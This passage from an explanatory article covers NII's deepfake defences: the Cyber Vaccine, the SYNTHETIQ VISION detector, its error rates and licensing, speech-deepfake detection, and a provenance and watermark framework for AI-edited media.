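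Simulating every deepfake program during training would be impractical, so the team used a single, extreme attack that blanks out the whole face. The neutraliser discards the face anyway, so it doesn't matter which program made the forgery, as long as the area around the face survives. Unlike a detector, the system does not need examples of a new face-swapping method.

Training minimises the sum of three errors:

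L = L_imp + L_rev + L_val

L_imp measures how much the vaccinated picture differs from the original, and L_rev does the same for the restored picture. L_val penalises the neutraliser for filling in a face when the picture was not vaccinated. An unvaccinated picture should therefore come back with a blank face, so that nobody mistakes an invented face for a recovered one. Programs trained to distinguish the two cases were about 99% accurate.

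The researchers measured the results on 200 video samples:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Similarity of restored face to original, with vaccine | 0.99 |
| Similarity when a network fills in the face without vaccine | 0.57 |
| Quality of vaccinated video | above 40 decibels |
| Quality of restored video | above 35 decibels |

The similarity score comes from a face-recognition network, and 1 is a perfect match. The decibel figures are peak signal-to-noise ratios, which compare a video with its original pixel by pixel. A ratio of 35 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. However, the networks worked on small images, for example 64 by 64 pixels.

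With actual deepfakes, the quality of the restoration depended on how much the forgery changed outside the face. After a swap with the original Deepfake program, Chang and colleagues recovered the face well, apart from some wrong skin tones and make-up colours. Restorations after SimSwap, which also changes areas outside the face, had more errors, especially around the eyebrows. After reenactment with X2Face, the system worked for small head movements but couldn't recover the original after large ones.

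The vaccine withstood large changes in brightness and contrast but failed suddenly under extreme blur or hue changes. Chang and colleagues did not test compression in their March 2023 preprint, so it doesn't show whether the hidden information would survive an upload to a video site. It may not, because the paper gives 30 to 50 decibels as the typical quality after lossy compression, which means compression errors can be as large as the changes that carry the hidden face.

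Someone also has to vaccinate a video before releasing it, so the vaccine cannot help with footage already online. It protects the footage rather than the person whose face a forger adds. If a forger puts a celebrity's face into someone else's video, vaccinating the celebrity's photographs makes no difference, because the video's owner would have had to vaccinate the video. Chang and colleagues tested the system against general image damage and existing deepfake programs, but not against a forger who knows about the vaccine and deliberately damages the area around the face.

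## Detectors in use and what Echizen says about the race

SYNTHETIQ VISION packages the laboratory's research for companies that have no specialists in neural networks. A customer's program uploads a video to a server. The software finds the faces in each frame, scores them and returns a copy of the video with the results marked on it. One part of the system queues incoming requests and another processes them, as Yasuda, Furuhashi and colleagues (2025) explain in a poster for an NII open house.

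The best-known customer is CyberAgent, a large Japanese advertising company that makes official 3D computer models of celebrities, which can stand in for them in commercials and online events. In 2023 it began using SYNTHETIQ VISION to find videos in which somebody else had swapped or altered a celebrity's face. JST, the public agency that funded the research, describes this in *First Practical Application of Deep Fake Video Detection Technology in Japan* (2025) as the first use of such a detector in an existing Japanese service.

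Online identity checks are another source of demand. A bank may ask a new customer to show their face to a phone camera, and a fraudster with a face-swapping program could pose as someone else. In his November 2023 slides, Echizen lists an unnamed Japanese company that licensed the detector for these checks in 2022. NII (2024) also gives a national motive, arguing that a Japanese detector would keep foreign technology from becoming the default standard.

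### Licence terms and disaster images

NII's documents show that it charges for licences to the program, contradicting a July 2026 JStories report that NII provides it "free to use" and that this is an open-source approach. NII's *国立情報学研究所によるフェイク顔映像の真贋自動判定プログラム「SYNTHETIQ VISION」のライセンス事業者を募集* (2023), a call for a company to run the licensing business, offers a non-exclusive, paid licence with the right to sublicense where necessary. Echizen's slides from 2023 and 2024 both list paid licences to CyberAgent, the identity-check company and several others. JStories may have confused the program with Echizen's research project, which publishes code and datasets.

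JStories also reported the detector's latest extension, which since June 2026 has let SYNTHETIQ VISION spot fake disaster pictures, such as AI-made photographs of floods and collapsed buildings, as well as fake faces. The news page of NII's *Global Research Center for Synthetic Media* (2021) has no entry about this, but it carries only three items in five years, so the omission is weak evidence against the report. The extension is plausible because NII had already done the groundwork. Yasuda and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the detector handled only faces and might cover other images later.

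The groundwork was part of a government-funded trial led by DataGrid, a Japanese generative-AI company. DataGrid (2025) describes a test set of 834 real disaster photographs and 834 fakes, each partly altered by a generative program to make the disaster look worse. Two published detectors, TruFor and MMFusion, classified 57.78% and 64.40% of the images correctly, not far above chance. Fine-tuning on the new dataset raised MMFusion's accuracy to 90.40%, but the training and test fakes came from the same process, so this figure measures accuracy only on fakes made that way. DataGrid considered the technology usable mainly by researchers and engineers at that stage. JStories gives no accuracy figure for the version that NII released.

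### Error rates and false alarms

Yasuda and colleagues report that SYNTHETIQ VISION is over 90% accurate on their own evaluation data. DataGrid reports an equal error rate (EER) of 3% on faces made with a wide range of old and new methods. On faces from six commercial services, including Midjourney and Adobe Firefly, accuracy was between 97.5% and 99.1%. All these figures come from test sets that the developers assembled. Neither document gives an error rate for the videos that customers submit, nor do Echizen's slides. The slides mention one real case, which isn't enough to establish an error rate. SYNTHETIQ VISION correctly identified as fake the March 2022 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to call for surrender.

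Even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. If a platform scans 100,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, a detector that wrongly flags 4% of real videos and misses 4% of fakes will flag 3,996 real videos and 96 fakes. An error rate of 4% is about the best figure from the laboratory's DINOv2 tests.

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fakes | 96 | 4 |
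| 99,900 real videos | 3,996 | 95,904 |

Only 96 of the 4,092 alarms are correct, or about one in 43. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4% to just under 0.1%. The platform could get closer to that by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more fakes.

The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checker who submits only suspicious videos. If 50 of 100 submissions are fake, it catches 48 and wrongly flags two real ones. Identity checks are more like the platform's case because most applicants are presumably honest. A bank therefore needs another way to check the people the detector flags.

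### What Echizen told the government panel

On 27 November 2023, Echizen presented his assessment to a Japanese communications ministry panel on online disinformation, of which he was a member. In his slides, he wrote that automated detection and fact-checking may become essential because they are effective and efficient, and then listed several difficulties.

New methods of generating deepfakes keep appearing, so operators must regularly update their datasets and retrain their detectors. Doing this while staying accurate on fakes made with known methods is expensive. Echizen also asks whether automated detection can work reliably across extremely diverse methods, and leaves the question open. His laboratory's results justify the doubt, since its multi-task network had an equal error rate of 42% on one unseen method.

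Echizen wants companies and universities to develop and test detectors together, and platforms to give researchers data, because many research benchmarks do not reflect real conditions. Automated fact-checking could complement detection, but someone would have to choose the "trustworthy sources" it relies on and keep them up to date. He also hopes for watermarks that identify content as AI-made and cannot be separated from it.

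Echizen repeated these points almost word for word in November 2024. By then his laboratory had better detectors based on DINOv2, but he still raised the question about diverse methods. He added that watermarks have various problems too, but did not name them.

### The gap before each update

In *Detecting the Undetectable*, a 2025 talk on fake speech, Yamagishi described the same problem as a trade-off: frequent updates raise costs, while infrequent ones lengthen the "zero-day" period, when a new method is in use but the detector has not yet been trained on it. If new methods appear at random times and an operator retrains every six months, a method is in use for an average of three months before the detector is trained on it. Monthly retraining cuts this to about two weeks but requires six times as many updates. In practice the gap is longer because collecting examples takes time.

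Continual training, the repeated retraining of a detector in use, would take less work if each update needed fewer examples. In his talk, Yamagishi cites a 2024 paper by Furuhashi, Wang, Yamagishi, Nguyen and Echizen, *Exploring Active Data Selection Strategies for Continuous Training in Deepfake Detection*. In active selection, a program picks from a large pool the examples likely to improve the detector most. This can make an update smaller, but somebody still has to fill the pool with fakes from the new method.

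Yamagishi also reports results on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that the nonprofit TrueMedia gathered from social media. People actually circulated these fakes, so the collection partly addresses Echizen's complaint about benchmarks. The results below are for audio only. AASIST is a widely used speech detector, P3 is an earlier one from NII, and AntiDeepfake is NII's newest. To build AntiDeepfake, Yamagishi's group took models already trained on natural speech and trained them further to distinguish real from generated speech, using 74,000 hours of recordings in more than 100 languages.

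| Detector | EER without examples from the benchmark | EER after fine-tuning on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 55.22% | 16.99% |
| P3 | 43.00% | 15.38% |
| AntiDeepfake | 27.76% | 12.52% |

Without examples from the benchmark, AASIST did worse than guessing. P3 had an accuracy of only 36%, although an EER of 43% means a better threshold would have given 57%. Broader training helped AntiDeepfake a lot, but all three detectors improved much more when given labelled examples of the kind of recording they would face.

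Yamagishi's group also found a way to use such examples without retraining AntiDeepfake. They stored labelled recordings from the benchmark in a database, and the program classifies each new recording by comparing it with the most similar ones stored there. This reduced the EER from 27.76% to 14.78%, almost as much as fine-tuning did. An operator could therefore respond to a new method by adding recordings to the database, which should shorten the gap but could not eliminate it.

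### Who holds the more hopeful view

JStories reports that established tools lost roughly 45 to 50 percent of their accuracy on a 2024 benchmark of real-world fakes, probably Deepfake-Eval-2024. It says "NII's researchers", whom it does not name, are more optimistic. They think models trained on real human data and on the output of thousands of generators can begin to catch kinds of fakes that were not in the training data.

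The closest statement by a named researcher comes from Yamagishi, who says in his talk that the large AntiDeepfake models are effective at detecting audio from unseen methods. The table partly supports him, since the 27.76% error rate is far lower than that of the older detectors, but it is still too high for a detector to work unsupervised. His claim is also about speech, not faces.

DataGrid makes a similar argument for faces in its report on the trial with NII. Nobody can know what future fakes will look like, but real photographs are plentiful, so a model trained on enough of them could learn the range of real images and treat anything outside it as suspect. For this reason, DataGrid used DINOv2, which Meta had trained on 142 million images selected from about 1.2 billion. DataGrid also trained a detector on nine generation methods, far fewer than the thousands that JStories mentions.

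Echizen was a partner in that trial, but the report is DataGrid's, and in his own slides he doesn't express the same confidence. DataGrid also reported that accuracy fell on some fakes made by generators that came out during the project year. It concluded that a detection service needs a quick and cheap way to adapt, which is close to what Echizen had told the panel.

### Published data and evasion

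Echizen also warned the panel that publishing a detector's training data or benchmarks could help people make fakes that evade it. Yet according to the same slides, his research project actively publishes its papers, programs and datasets.

The warning applies at least partly to the project's own releases. In his slides, Echizen names MesoNet and Capsule-Forensics as the research behind SYNTHETIQ VISION, and anyone can download DINOv2. An attacker could use these to build a copy of a commercial detector and test fakes against it. Even a rough copy might be enough, since perturbations often carry over between models.

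Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside researchers were able to test MesoNet on 22 newer generation methods because its design was public. Without such tests, customers would depend on the developer's own figures. Secrecy doesn't stop an attacker who can submit videos to a detector and see the scores, either. Echizen gives no example of anyone using published data to evade a detector, so it is hard to say how large the risk is. A reasonable compromise would be to publish older detectors and datasets but keep the current model and its test set private except to independent testers.

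### When honest users also edit with AI

All these detectors classify items as real or fake. In *Navigating Real and Fake in the Era of Advanced Generative AI*, Nguyen, Liang, Yamagishi and Echizen (2025) argue that whether an item is real or fake is no longer the right question. NVIDIA's Maxine, a system for video calls, can redirect a speaker's gaze towards the camera and translate their speech in real time, with matching lip movements. Descript lets users change a video by editing its transcript. Both rely on techniques much like those that forgers use for reenactment and fake speech.

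Developers of detectors therefore have no good way to label AI-enhanced calls in their training data. If they label the calls as fake, the detector will flag honest callers. If they label them as real, the detector will receive contradictory examples, and an attacker who takes control of Maxine could produce fakes that pass. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this, but the blending experiment on GenD gives it some support, because GenD became worse at finding fakes when researchers labelled harmlessly blended faces as real. Honest editing also weakens DataGrid's argument, because what counts as a "real" image changes as more people edit their images with AI.

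Nguyen and colleagues propose asking three other questions: whether a person, an AI system or both made the item (provenance), whether the maker wanted to inform, entertain or deceive (intention), and how someone presents the item and how the audience understands it (context).

In August 2026, a video of water blasting off a manhole cover in Tokyo drew more than 2.3 million views after a rainstorm. The Japan Fact-check Center (2026) found that the video was real but two years old. Even a perfect deepfake detector would not have flagged it, because only the context was false. DataGrid's trial included a tool for such cases, which searches the web for earlier copies of a picture and lists their dates.

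In the second case, an image resembling a campaign poster for a candidate for governor of Okinawa spread online. The Japan Fact-check Center found SynthID, a watermark for AI-made images, in the image, and the campaign denied having made the poster. The watermark showed that the image was made with AI, but a campaign may also use AI for its own posters, so the denial was still needed to show that the image did not come from the candidate.

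### Eleven defences and two case studies

Nguyen and colleagues follow an item from the camera through an AI editing system to the audience and list eleven points where an attacker could interfere. They also propose eleven kinds of defence, which the table groups by where they apply.

| Place | Possible attack | Proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or microphone | Show it a deepfake, or replace its signal | Checks for fakes held up to the device, repeated identity checks, digital signatures, watermarks on the captured signal |
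| Connections | Change data on the way | Encryption |
| Extra information, such as the listener's language | Change it to alter the result | Encryption or watermarks |
| AI editing system | Replace its model or training data | Protection against tampering, deepfake detection on what comes in, watermarks on what goes out |
| Website or app | Replace the published item | Digital signatures, deepfake detection, watermark checks, a visible statement of purpose and editing history |
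| Screen or loudspeaker | Replace the item just before playback | Digital signatures, deepfake detection, watermark checks |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that stops matching if anyone changes the file. The scheme still includes deepfake detection, but the detector looks for alterations that the watermarks and editing history don't account for, rather than for any alteration by AI.

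The first case study is a video call through a system like Maxine. The camera signs its signal. The server checks the signal for deepfakes, corrects the speaker's gaze, and watermarks the result, so the listener's device can accept the corrected gaze as a known edit. If an impostor replaces the camera signal with a face swap, the signature should be missing or wrong.

The second case study covers offline editing with programs like Descript. The editor has more time and may be the attacker, so Nguyen and colleagues add identity checks and require the editor to declare a purpose, which the program stores in the file. They did not build either case study's system, attack it or measure how often its defences failed, though they say the case studies demonstrate the "feasibility and effectiveness" of the approach.

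### Whether these defences leave the race

People who want to prove that their media are genuine can avoid the race by using signatures and encryption. A broadcaster that signs its videos can show that a copy is unaltered, however good deepfakes become, because a better face-swapping program does not make a signature easier to forge. DataGrid's trial included a tool that reads signatures in C2PA, a common format for recording who made a file and when.

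However, the benefit depends on cooperation. Nguyen and colleagues expect attackers to run their programs privately, because public services ban malicious use and could expose them. A private program doesn't have to add a watermark, and an attacker who declares a purpose can lie. A missing signature proves little while most genuine videos also lack one. Viewers still need a detector or a fact-checker for these files.

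The other parts of the scheme require attackers to defeat watermarks and signatures instead of detectors. An attacker can try to remove a watermark, copy one onto another file, steal a signing key or point a genuine camera at a screen showing a deepfake. In the last case, the signature would be valid, and only a detector at the camera could catch the fraud. Watermarks also have to survive compression and editing, as does the Cyber Vaccine. These measures can still help the defender, because protecting a key is probably easier than recognising the output of every future generator.

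Echizen's current research assumes that the race between fakes and defences will continue. NII's *SYNTHETIQ X* describes a project that combines a large collection of real and fake media with many generation and defence models, so that researchers can practise both making fakes and defending against them.
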